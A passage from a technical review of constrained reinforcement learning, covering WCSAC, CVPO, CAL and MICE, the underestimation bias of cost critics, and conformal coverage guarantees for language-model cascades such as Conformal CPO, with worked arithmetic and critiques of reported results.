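*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the oscillation. The average over all training policies can meet the limit while the final policy, the one people deploy, does not. The method shrinks λ slightly at each update, by a factor of 1 − ατ, and rewards randomness in the policy. In the example above, τ = 1 would make the cost settle at 26.4 instead of 25 (own arithmetic), so τ must be small or the limit tighter.

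The guarantee for the final policy covers an off-policy version that adds one fresh episode to its data per update. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin and that the critics' errors stay within known bounds. In the simplest setting, with a table of states, halving the permitted error takes about 64 times as many episodes, compared with about 16,000 times in an earlier analysis (own calculation from the stated rates). The method also needs an optimistic critic, which encourages exploration by overestimating the combined value of reward and constraint satisfaction. This suits a guarantee about the final policy, but a cautious operator would want the critic to underestimate that value during training.

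### WCSAC: a limit on the tail

SAC-Lagrangian limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example in which a policy meets the limit on average but exceeds it in 81% of episodes.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), replaces the average cost with the CVaR of the future cost. It assumes this cost is Gaussian, so the CVaR is Q_C + k_ε√V, as in off-policy TRC. One network learns the mean Q_C and another the variance V. The multiplier rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds d. Yang and colleagues argue that replaying old data reduces the number of unsafe interactions needed for learning, and that users can set how cautious the policy is by choosing ε. They report better risk control than methods based on expected cost.

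The variance is the delicate part. Its training target is

c² + 2γc·E[Q_C′] + γ²·E[V′ + Q_C′²] − Q_C²,

where the primes mark values at the next step. Let c = 1 and γ = 1, and let the next step have a mean of 19 and a variance of 4. With the correct Q_C of 20, the target is 404 − 400 = 4. If the critic's Q_C is 20.2, only 1% too high, the target is about −4 (own arithmetic). Wu and colleagues found this way of learning a variance less stable than measuring the spread among several critics, and suspect that it partly explains WCSAC's weaker results in their tests.

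The Gaussian assumption is another weakness. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), a longer version of the work, the inventors Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian critic may underestimate cost. They add a critic that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution, which is more conservative and did better where costs were not Gaussian.

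The multiplier still depends on the critic even when the critic learns quantiles. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes how the policy can violate its limit if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, because the penalty then stays too weak.

A test from October 2026 gave mixed results. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) ran the Gaussian version on four simulated locomotion tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. All three training runs met the limit for the cheetah and the ant, but not for the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker. The test fixed λ at 5, so it provides little evidence about the adaptive multiplier. Each check used 100 episodes, so the measured CVaR depended on only ten of them (own arithmetic).

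### CVPO: choose the action probabilities first

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, see the multiplier's learning rate as the main weakness of primal-dual methods. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is infinite if the policy violates its limit and zero if the policy is safely within it. A rule that adjusts the multiplier gradually must therefore track a value that jumps between these extremes. Their algorithm, CVPO, instead splits each update into two stages, following the statistical method of expectation-maximisation.

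The first stage, the E-step, ignores the neural network and looks for a target distribution q over the actions in each state:

maximise E_q[Q_R] subject to E_q[Q_C] ≤ d and KL(q‖π) ≤ δ,

with all three quantities averaged over states. Here π is the current policy. This is a convex problem, and its solution has the form

q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (Q_R(s,a) − λQ_C(s,a)) / η ),

where λ is the price of cost and η comes from the KL limit. The algorithm finds both numbers afresh at each update, so λ has no learning rate.

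For the question-answering controller's decision in the earlier table, with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a 15% limit on errors and δ = 0.01, the solution is q = (0.545, 0.366, 0.089), with λ ≈ 6.4 cents per wrong answer, close to CPO's 6.6. This solution meets both limits exactly, so it doesn't need a line search (own arithmetic).

The second stage, the M-step, trains the network to imitate q. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it amounts to minimising KL(q‖π′) for the new policy π′. A trust region also limits the KL divergence between π′ and the old policy π, just as a separate KL limit keeps q near π.

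The E-step's optimality guarantee assumes that the critics' values are correct. If Q_C is too low, q satisfies a looser limit than intended. Q_C also describes the cost of taking one action from q and then following the old policy, so, as in CPO, the prediction becomes less accurate as q moves away from that policy. The network may also fit q imperfectly. If the controller's new probabilities were (0.56, 0.35, 0.09), the error rate would be 15.15%, although q was exactly at 15% (own arithmetic). The M-step's trust region gives a worst-case bound on such violations but doesn't rule them out.

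Liu and colleagues report that CVPO is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy methods. Their measure counts both the interactions and the violations needed to reach a given reward, so the figure doesn't mean that CVPO needs 1,000 times fewer episodes. Wu and colleagues confirm a significant gain in sample efficiency but find CVPO slow to compute, because the E-step samples many actions.

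### Why cost critics err low

SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC and CVPO all favour actions with a low estimated cost, so they tend to underestimate the cost of the actions they choose, even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose every available action has a true cost of 27, the limit is 25, and the critic's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3. The optimiser picks the action with the lowest estimate, which can fall below the limit even though every action's true cost exceeds it.

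| Number of actions | Average estimate for the chosen action | Chance that it appears to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 25.3 | 44% |
| 5 | 23.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 22.4 | 95% |

The true cost is 27 in every row. The estimate for the chosen action is too low because the optimiser picked that action partly for the error that lowered its estimated cost.

The bias then spreads, because the critic's estimate for one state is part of the target for the state before it. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.05 at every step builds up to about 5 (own arithmetic). Replayed data can make this worse, since the critic's errors are larger for actions that the old policies rarely took.

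Wu and colleagues measured the underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian by comparing the critic's estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the estimates were far too low and the policies often violated their limits. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in two on-policy algorithms, CPO and a PID-controlled Lagrangian method, using 1,000 test episodes for each comparison. Since on-policy algorithms don't use replay, replay can't be the only cause of the bias.

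The selection argument may not explain all of the bias in CPO, because CPO never picks the lowest of several cost estimates when it trains its critic. The critic would also underestimate cost if it lagged behind a policy whose costs were rising, and the measurements don't separate the two explanations. CPO can measure its current cost from fresh episodes, so a biased critic mainly distorts the predicted effect of an update, whereas in SAC-Lagrangian the bias also affects the estimate of the policy's current cost.

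### Conservative cost estimates

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. Their algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), estimates cost as the average of the critics' estimates plus k times their standard deviation. If four critics give 21, 23, 26 and 30, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is 3.4, so with k = 0.5 the conservative estimate is 26.7 (own arithmetic). The experiments used four critics for locomotion and six for navigation, with k = 0.5 on all tasks but one.

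In the example with five equally costly actions, one critic gave an average estimate of 23.5 for the chosen action. Averaging four critics with independent errors raises this to 25.3, and adding half the standard deviation of their estimates raises it to about 26.4, close to the true 27 (own arithmetic). But critics trained on the same data share some errors, and an error common to all of them doesn't increase the standard deviation.

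The margin makes the policy too cautious wherever the critics disagree. CAL therefore adds a stabilising term to the multiplier, taken from the *augmented Lagrangian* method. The policy update uses

max(0, λ + κ · (conservative estimate − d))

in place of λ, where κ is a constant. With λ = 50, κ = 10 and d = 25, an estimate of 28 raises the effective multiplier to 80 at once, and an estimate of 22 lowers it to 20 (own arithmetic). This resembles the proportional term in SPIL. As the policy settles down, new data concentrate around it, the critics come to agree, and the safety margin shrinks. Wu and colleagues prove that, near a local optimum, a large enough κ makes the changes in policy and multiplier die down. The proof doesn't supply the value, and the experiments used anything from 10 to 1,000.

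In tests, removing the margin (k = 0) made violations much more frequent, and on two navigation tasks the policy never met its limit. Removing the stabilising term (κ = 0) made performance oscillate severely.

CAL also makes about 20 updates per environment step, more than the methods it was compared with. To check whether this alone explained its advantage, Wu and colleagues gave the other methods more updates, which improved their rewards but not their constraint satisfaction.

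Over six training runs per task, CAL did better than WCSAC, CVPO and a PID-controlled version of SAC-Lagrangian when data were scarce. It also needed far fewer samples to reach rewards comparable to those of the best on-policy methods, which trained for five million steps. None of those on-policy methods met the limit on every task, though one earned more reward than CAL on several navigation tasks.

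Wu and colleagues then tested the algorithms on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertisement slots and must achieve a target return for each advertiser. The platform allowed one policy update a week, so nearly all learning came from old data. The table shows results from the fourth week, with payments in normalised units.

| Algorithm | Payments | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
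| CAL | 226.4 | 17.3% |
| CUP (a projection method) | 95.8 | 19.5% |
| SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier | 58.2 | 23.1% |
| CVPO | 51.1 | 20.5% |
| WCSAC | 25.6 | 22.7% |

CAL earned more than twice as much reward as any other method and had the lowest violation rate. But that rate was still high, at 17.3%, and only about two percentage points below CUP's.

### MICE: remembering where costs occurred

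Gao and colleagues correct the bias at the places where it does most harm. Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. Each new state then receives an *intrinsic cost* c_I, an artificial surcharge that depends on its squared distance ℓ² from the ten nearest states in memory:

c_I = √( Σ 0.001 / (ℓ² + 0.001) ).

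Before normalisation, the added cost is 3.2 for a state identical to all ten neighbours, 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from each of them, and 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1 (own arithmetic). The critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′,a′). β rises if the critic's estimates are below the costs of sampled episodes and falls if they are above.

MICE has two versions, one based on CPO and one on the PID-controlled Lagrangian method, and both need fresh data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) suggests that the idea could in principle work with off-policy learning.

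The CPO version replaces the cost advantage in the surrogate with one that includes the surcharge. This lowers CPO's worst-case bound by I, the discounted total of the surcharges. MICE effectively tightens the limit by I, much like a backoff, but the amount depends on how often the policy comes near states known to be unsafe. Gao and colleagues define I over the new policy's episodes, but their proof supports the bound only if I is computed over the old policy's states. The improvement is modest when CPO's bound is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M_C = 0.01, that bound allows an overshoot of about 14, and surcharges totalling 2 lower it to 12 (own arithmetic).

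The MICE paper also proves that the critic converges to the true cost, but only because the surcharge shrinks to zero. The formula for β multiplies the surcharge by γ^n at the nth update, and with γ = 0.99 this factor is below 1% by update 500 (own arithmetic). If the critic were still biased by then, MICE would no longer correct it.

The experiments covered navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six runs per method. MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was based on, with similar or better rewards, and in the locomotion tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates ended close to the true values. A simpler remedy adapted from the TD3 algorithm, taking the higher of two critics' estimates, reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

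Gao and colleagues also replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. Where the extra cost applies therefore seems to matter more than its size.

### How the families compare

| Family | Constraint satisfaction during training | Data | Tight probability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and off-policy TRC | Worst-case bound for each update, usually too loose to use | Fresh episodes; TRC also reuses recent ones | CPO needs an indicator cost; TRC assumes a Gaussian tail |
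| SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC | No bound for single updates; critic bias weakens the penalty | Full replay | WCSAC limits CVaR, but its Gaussian version can underestimate the tail |
| CVPO | Worst-case bound from the trust region | Full replay | Limits an expected cost, so needs an indicator |
| CAL | No bound, but fewer violations than the other replay methods in its own tests | Full replay, about 20 updates per step | Needs an indicator and critics that disagree |
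| MICE | CPO's bound, lowered by the surcharge | Fresh episodes | Needs an indicator and remembered violations |

Wu and colleagues tested CAL against WCSAC and CVPO but not against CPO. Gao and colleagues tested MICE against CPO and other on-policy methods but not against any replay method, so no direct comparison exists between the two remedies for underestimation. The experiments also differ in tasks, limits and numbers of steps, so it is unsafe to combine their results into a ranking.

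There is least evidence about tight probability limits, where a small bias matters most. Suppose that five actions each lead to a violation 3% of the time and that the limit is 2%. If the critic estimates each rate from 300 independent episodes, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, and the lowest of the five estimates is 1.8% on average (own arithmetic). The optimiser would accept that action as safe.

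Both remedies need violations in the data, so they are weakest when violations are rare. If the buffer holds 50 episodes with a given action, there is a 22% chance that none of them contains a violation (own arithmetic). The estimates from CAL's critics could then all be near zero, which would leave almost no safety margin, and MICE would have no violations to store in its memory. Wu and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a navigation task with sparse costs, where even the conservative estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. For settings such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets and using importance resampling to correct for the difference in policies.

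## Coverage constraints: policies that return a set of answers

Unlike a robot, which must commit to one action, the question-answering controller can return several answers when it is uncertain which is right. The constraint requires *coverage*, the probability that the returned set contains the correct answer, to be at least 1 − α. This is equivalent to limiting the probability of a miss, a set without the correct answer, to α. Coverage has an advantage over a robot's violation rate because an operator can raise coverage after training by making the sets larger.

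### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how large the sets must be. It needs a score that measures how badly an answer fits a question, and *calibration data*, which are questions with known answers that played no part in building the score. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses a score that requires only repeated sampling. A language model answers the same question 16 times, and each answer's score is the share of samples that gave a different answer. A low score means the model usually gives that answer.

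Suppose there are n = 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1. The operator computes the score of each correct answer and sorts the 19 scores. The threshold q is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, which we take to be 0.80. On a new question with four options, the model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, which gives scores of 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. The *prediction set* contains every answer with a score of at most 0.80, so it is {A, B}. With a threshold of 0.50, it would be {A}.

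The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. The set misses the correct answer only if that score ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20 = 10% (own arithmetic). Ties can only raise coverage, and without ties it is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. The formal condition is *exchangeability*: every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so a poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets.

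Coverage of 90% is an average over questions. If answer sets cover 97.5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard, the average is still 90%. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 200 calibration questions, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points (own arithmetic).

### An exemption for unsolvable questions

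Si and colleagues let the controller keep several actions open at once. It follows every action in its set, so it may keep the base answer, keep the guide answer and also go on to another round. Only another round leads to further choices. Four rounds therefore produce at most eight answers, and the number of branches does not explode. The problem is to

minimise E[ spending + λ · set size ] subject to P( the set contains the correct answer, or no sequence of actions could have produced it ) ≥ 1 − α.

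The weight λ discourages large sets and may be zero. The second half of the constraint exempts *unsolvable* questions, those where none of the eight possible answers is correct. This exemption ensures that the constraint can always be met, because a controller that returns all eight answers then has 100% coverage by definition. "Adjusted coverage" below means coverage with this exemption.

Adjusted coverage can hide how often users get a correct answer. With adjusted coverage of 90%, a pair of models that leaves 5% of questions unsolvable returns the correct answer for 85% of questions. A weaker pair that leaves 40% unsolvable can have the same adjusted coverage while returning the correct answer for only 50% of questions and missing one in six of those it could have solved (own arithmetic). Replacing a model with a worse one can even make the constraint easier to satisfy. Readers need the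 share of unsolvable questions to tell such pairs apart, but the results tables of Si and colleagues don't include it.

The exemption also depends on the number of rounds and on luck. Eight independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time (own arithmetic), which means few multiple-choice questions are likely to be unsolvable. Random guessing doesn't help in this way on open questions.

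Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, handle the same limitation by lowering the target instead of exempting the failures. They use conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each training question. They point out that coverage cannot exceed the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and they set the permitted miss rate at the unsolved share plus 0.05. If 30% of questions are unsolved, the target becomes 65% of all questions. An adjusted target of 90% would require correct answers for 60% of all questions (own arithmetic), which is a similar standard, but an operator learns much more from the 65% figure than from the 90% one.

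### From action probabilities to sets

Searching over all rules that assign a set of actions to each observation would be difficult. Conformal CPO instead trains an ordinary policy network and applies a threshold κ to its probabilities. Si and colleagues write π for this network's policy, but it also collects the training data, so it is the behaviour policy μ in the notation used so far. The action set is

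C(o) = { a : μ(a|o) ≥ κ }.

A second policy, S, chooses uniformly at random from that set, and it serves as the target policy. With μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the base answer, the guide answer and another round, the threshold has these effects (own arithmetic):

| Threshold κ | Actions in the set | Uniform policy S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | Undefined |
| 0.4 | Base answer | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.2 | Base answer, guide answer | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
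| 0.05 | All three | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Lowering κ from 0.4 to 0.2 adds an answer without extra computation because both models have already run, but lowering it to 0.05 requires another round.

In each iteration, the algorithm runs μ on a batch of ten questions and updates two critics, one for spending and one for adjusted coverage. Both critics use V-trace with a cap of 1 to estimate values for S from μ's data. The algorithm then updates S with CPO, minimising the surrogate spending subject to an estimated coverage of at least 1 − α and a KL divergence of at most 0.01 between the new and old versions of S. κ stays fixed during this update, and a smooth curve replaces the hard threshold so that the update has a gradient. Finally, the algorithm adjusts κ according to whether the sets contained the correct answers.

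The uniform policy makes the training problem manageable, but it spends less than the set-valued controller. If the set contains all three actions in every round, the controller always pays for four rounds. S continues to another round only a third of the time, so it pays for 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 ≈ 1.48 rounds on average (own arithmetic). The objective adds up spending only along the single path that S takes, so it understates how much keeping "another round" in the set adds to the controller's spending.

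### The coverage estimate counts correct paths

The estimate of coverage has a similar problem. S selects one answer, while the constraint concerns the whole set. If the sets along a path have sizes |C(o₁)|, |C(o₂)| and so on, S follows that path with probability one divided by their product. Si and colleagues therefore multiply each correct answer by the product:

P( set contains the correct answer ) ≤ E_S[ ∏ |C(o_t)| · 1{S's answer is correct} ].

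The weight cancels the probability of the path, so every correct path in the set contributes 1. The right-hand side is therefore the expected *number* of correct paths in the set, which, by the union bound again, is at least the probability that the set contains any.

Suppose the set contains the base answer and the guide answer, and both are correct. S chooses each with probability 1/2, and each has weight 2, so the estimate is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. The true coverage is 1. Surplus correct answers on easy questions can then make up for misses on hard ones. Consider a controller that returns both answers after one round, with these results for 100 questions (own arithmetic):

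| Outcome | Questions | Counted as covered | Counted by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One answer correct | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsolvable | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Solvable, but both answers wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 120 |

The algorithm requires the estimate to be at least 90%. The estimate is 120%, so the update does not push coverage up, even though the controller misses 30% of the questions. Such double counting must be common, because the guide model is meant to confirm the base answer when it is right.

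The condition is therefore a relaxation of the coverage constraint. A safe approximation would need a lower bound on coverage, and the simplest one leaves out the weights. If S's randomly chosen answer is correct, the set must contain the correct answer, so adjusted coverage is at least S's own accuracy plus the unsolvable share. In the example, this lower bound is 65%. Requiring the bound to reach 90% would be safe but very strict, since the bound gives hardly any credit for returning more than one answer.

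The algorithm also replaces the average over S with an average over data from μ, using capped importance ratios. Capping lowers the estimate, so the final figure is not a reliable upper bound. The policy update therefore cannot guarantee coverage, so the guarantee has to come from the threshold.

### Updating the threshold during training

The threshold updates come from *online* conformal prediction, which adjusts its threshold after every question instead of computing it once. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study the rule

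q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t · (miss_t − α),

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and η_t is the step size. The set contains all answers with a score of at most q, so a miss makes the next sets larger and a hit makes them slightly smaller. At α = 0.1, one miss balances nine hits.

Conformal CPO keeps actions with a probability of *at least* κ, so its sets grow when κ falls. Substituting q = 1 − κ reverses the sign:

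κ_{t+1} = κ_t − η_t · (miss_t − α).

The paper prints this update with a plus sign, so a miss raises κ and shrinks the set, which makes further misses more likely. If κ starts at 0.2, the step is fixed at 0.05 and the miss rate is 20%, twice the permitted rate, then over ten questions the correct rule lowers κ to 0.15, while the printed rule raises it to 0.25 (own arithmetic). If there are too few misses, the printed rule lowers κ and expands the sets until they contain everything.

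This is probably an error in the text and not in the code. One baseline in the experiments applies online conformal prediction to ordinary CPO, and its coverage stays between 87.5% and 90.1% for a target of 90%, which would be unlikely if the threshold moved in the wrong direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026), a follow-up to Conformal CPO with the same first author, gives the correct direction. Anyone who implements the method from the 2025 paper should change the sign.

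With the correct sign, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer two different guarantees. The first holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chose. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the starting threshold is in that range and the step sizes never increase, then after T updates

| average coverage so far − (1 − α) | ≤ (B + η₁) / (η_T · T).

Si and colleagues use steps proportional to t^(−0.6). With B = 1, η₁ = 1 and 2,000 updates, the bound is about 0.096, so average coverage could be between about 80% and nearly 100% (own arithmetic). The bound applies to coverage averaged over the whole of training, so large sets late in training can make up for many early misses. It does not guarantee how well the final policy covers new questions.

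The second guarantee does concern the final policy. Coverage converges to 1 − α if all of the following hold:

- The questions are independent draws from one distribution, and the score function at each step depends only on earlier questions.
- The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The scores converge in distribution to a limit that is continuous and has a unique (1 − α) quantile.

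Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) meet the second condition. The third requires the policy to stabilise, which Si and colleagues assume but don't prove. The first condition looks doubtful in their experiments. Training takes 1,500 to 2,000 updates with ten questions each, but the two datasets have only 1,000 and 560 training questions, so each question is used between 15 and 36 times (own arithmetic). After the first pass, coverage is measured on questions the network has already trained on.

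A constant step size would allow a tighter bound on average coverage, about one percentage point with η = 0.05 and 2,000 updates (own arithmetic). But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with constant steps, the coverage of individual sets keeps returning to values near 0 and near 1, even if the data distribution never changes. A chance run of misses moves the threshold so far that the next sets contain every possible answer, a long run of hits eventually makes the sets empty, and these opposite errors cancel in the average.

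### Calibrating the final policy

After training, Si and colleagues discard the last threshold and compute a new one by ordinary conformal prediction on 200 held-out questions. This works even if the policy hasn't converged.

Each question has a highest κ at which its set still contains the correct answer. A path stays in the set as long as κ is no higher than the smallest action probability along it. If the guide answer in the first round is correct and has probability 0.3, the question is covered up to κ = 0.3. If only the second-round guide answer is correct, and the probabilities are 0.1 for continuing to that round and 0.4 for then giving that answer, the question is covered up to κ = 0.1. If several paths are correct, the question takes the highest value among them. Unsolvable questions are covered at any κ. For 200 questions and α = 0.1, the threshold for κ is the 20th-lowest of the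 questions' values, which guarantees adjusted coverage of at least 181/201 ≈ 90.05% (own derivation).

The calibration questions must be exchangeable with the questions users will ask, and the operator must not have used them for training or for choosing settings. If the operator trains five controllers and keeps the one that does best on the calibration questions, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. It also stops holding if the models change or users start asking harder questions.

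The final calibration would give the same coverage guarantee to any controller that assigns probabilities to actions, however badly it was trained. Good coverage in the experiments is therefore not evidence that the training algorithm works. The algorithm's benefit, if any, would have to be lower spending or smaller sets.

### The experiments

Si and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, whose open questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. The base model was LLaMA-2-7B or LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the guide was always GPT-4o. The test set had 200 questions.

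Conformal CPO has three main baselines. "CPO batch" trains an ordinary CPO policy that gives one answer, then calibrates a threshold on held-out questions. "CPO online" updates the threshold during training. UALA applies fixed thresholds to GPT-4o's uncertainty, without a learned policy. The table shows results for α = 0.1 and λ = 0. Each cell gives the spending in cents for the test set, the adjusted coverage and the average set size. The last column, calculated for this report, gives Conformal CPO's saving against CPO batch and CPO online.

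| Dataset, base model | UALA | CPO batch | CPO online | Conformal CPO | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2 | 9.15 / 92.3% / 2.00 | 7.84 / 90.5% / 2.19 | 7.48 / 89.7% / 2.38 | 6.55 / 90.2% / 2.35 | 16%, 12% |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.01 / 92.3% / 2.00 | 8.01 / 93.2% / 3.58 | 8.83 / 87.5% / 3.11 | 7.06 / 90.1% / 3.18 | 12%, 20% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2 | 16.99 / 92.0% / 2.00 | 22.25 / 90.2% / 4.20 | 19.07 / 90.1% / 3.46 | 7.95 / 92.0% / 2.14 | 64%, 58% |
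| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2 | 16.10 / 89.3% / 2.00 | 12.12 / 91.7% / 2.36 | 11.76 / 87.8% / 2.53 | 10.82 / 90.1% / 2.66 | 11%, 8% |

Conformal CPO cost the least in all four settings. Its savings against calibrated CPO range from 8% to 64%, a wider range than the 12% to 27% given in the paper's discussion. Six of the eight figures lie between 8% and 20%. Against UALA, the savings range from 12% to 53%. In a version where GPT-4o does all the reasoning and decides when to stop, HotpotQA cost 827 cents for 90.8% coverage, so most of the saving comes from combining the two models rather than from how the controller learns.

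The two largest savings come from MMLU with LLaMA-2, where ordinary CPO failed. CPO's uncalibrated policy reached only 70% coverage, so calibration had to lower the threshold until the controller ran 2.9 rounds per question. Si and colleagues say that CPO often fails to find the best policy at high coverage levels and can diverge when data are noisy or scarce. More stable training is a benefit, but the tables don't show how results vary between training runs, so one bad run could account for much of the gap.

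A simpler rule might have done as well in that setting. Conformal CPO averaged 1.08 rounds and 2.14 answers per question, so it nearly always stopped after the first round and returned both answers. In a separate test with α = 0.2, UALA stopped after one round and returned a single answer, with coverage of 88.9% for 7.61 cents. Returning the second answer as well would have cost nothing and could not have lowered coverage. A controller that always returns both first-round answers, without any learning, could therefore have come close to 92.0% for 7.95 cents. The comparison doesn't include such a controller.

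On HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.2, the average set is exactly twice the average number of rounds for both CPO batch (3.58 and 1.79) and Conformal CPO (3.18 and 1.59). Both controllers seem to have returned every answer from every round, counting an answer twice when the two models agreed, so users would see fewer distinct answers than the set sizes in the table indicate. With LLaMA-2, a positive λ reduced the average set on MMLU from 2.14 to 1.48 for only 0.1 cents more, but on HotpotQA it reduced the set only from 2.35 to 2.22 and raised spending by 7%.

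With 200 test questions, the standard error of 90% coverage is about 2.1 percentage points, so the differences in coverage between the Conformal CPO results are too small to mean much. A controller with 87% true coverage would show at least 90% in about one test in eight (own arithmetic). The paper also reports results over 100 random evaluation splits, which are more informative than a single split, though reshuffling a limited pool of questions doesn't add new ones.

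The advantage almost disappears at α = 0.2. On HotpotQA with LLaMA-2, Conformal CPO cost 4.64 cents, against 4.66 for CPO batch, 4.71 for CPO online and 4.64 for UALA, because one answer after one round already meets the 80% target. On MMLU with LLaMA-2, Conformal CPO returned 0.90 answers per question on average, so at least one question in ten got no answer. Its coverage was 80.1%, while UALA always gave an answer and covered 88.9% for the same 7.61 cents. Calibration raises the threshold until coverage falls to the target, whether or not this saves money. With λ = 0, a better rule would withhold an answer only when doing so avoids another round.

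Si and colleagues tested the stricter α = 0.05 only on HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.2. In that test, Conformal CPO saved 7% compared with CPO batch and 19% compared with CPO online (own arithmetic). Its coverage was 95.4%, while CPO online reached only 89.4%.

### Guarantees for cascades and single decisions

Dou and colleagues guarantee accuracy for a similar combination of cheap and expensive models without training a controller. Each model in the cascade has its own conformal threshold. If a model's prediction set contains exactly one answer, the cascade returns it; otherwise the question goes to the next, more expensive model. With K models, each calibrated at level α, the probability that the cascade accepts a wrong answer is at most Kα, because each model contributes at most α. To keep that probability to at most 10% with two models, each is calibrated at α = 0.05.

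The cheap model answers every question, so the expected cost of a two-model cascade is c₁ + c₂ · P(the first set doesn't contain exactly one answer). If the models cost 1 and 2.7 and the cheap one returns a single answer for 80% of questions, the average cost is 1.54, or 43% less than always using the expensive model. Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, and the cascades beat the best heuristic cascade on most combinations of family and benchmark. But if the last model's set still has several answers, the cascade returns the most frequent one, and the bound does not cover this case. Dou and colleagues say that this is rare in practice, but it leaves a gap much like the exemption for unsolvable questions.

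Dou and colleagues contrast their method with C3PO, a cascade method from 2025 that limits the probability of exceeding a spending budget instead of the probability of a wrong answer. (It has nothing to do with the trust-region algorithm of the same name.)

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) applies conformal methods to a single decision, whether to treat a person. The method limits the probability that the policy treats someone who would have done better without treatment. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person in the data either received the treatment or did not. The method therefore calibrates on observable stand-ins for harm, and in randomised experiments the limit holds for any finite sample and any outcome model. The denominator again matters, because the limit applies to the whole population and not only to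 those treated. If the limit α is 5% and the policy treats only 10% of people, up to half of those treated could be harmed (own arithmetic).

Set-valued treatment policies, which recommend several options, face a related difficulty. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that data on past treatments don't show which treatment was best, so calibration must use estimated labels, and errors in these can leave coverage too low. The question-answering controller avoids both difficulties because its calibration questions come with correct answers.

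### Conformal thresholds inside training

Calibration during training can also reduce computation. In C-GRPO, the language model keeps generating answers to a training question until its prediction set contains a single answer or it reaches the maximum number, so it stops early on easy questions. Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrate the thresholds as the model improves and report generating 49% to 70% fewer answers than with a fixed number per question, at matched accuracy. Their coverage theorem requires separate calibration data for choosing α and for computing the thresholds. The reported experiments used the same data for both, but a later check found that separating them changed the number of answers for fewer than 4% of questions.

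*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the score itself. It fine-tunes a language model that plans a robot's actions, with an extra loss that shrinks the prediction set only if the set already contains the correct action. Otherwise, the training focuses on accuracy.

*Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to clipping rather than to sets of answers. It uses quantiles of recent importance ratios, adjusted for response length, to set where clipping begins, aiming to clip a chosen share of responses as the policy changes. This share does not measure how many answers are correct.

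### When a new policy changes the data

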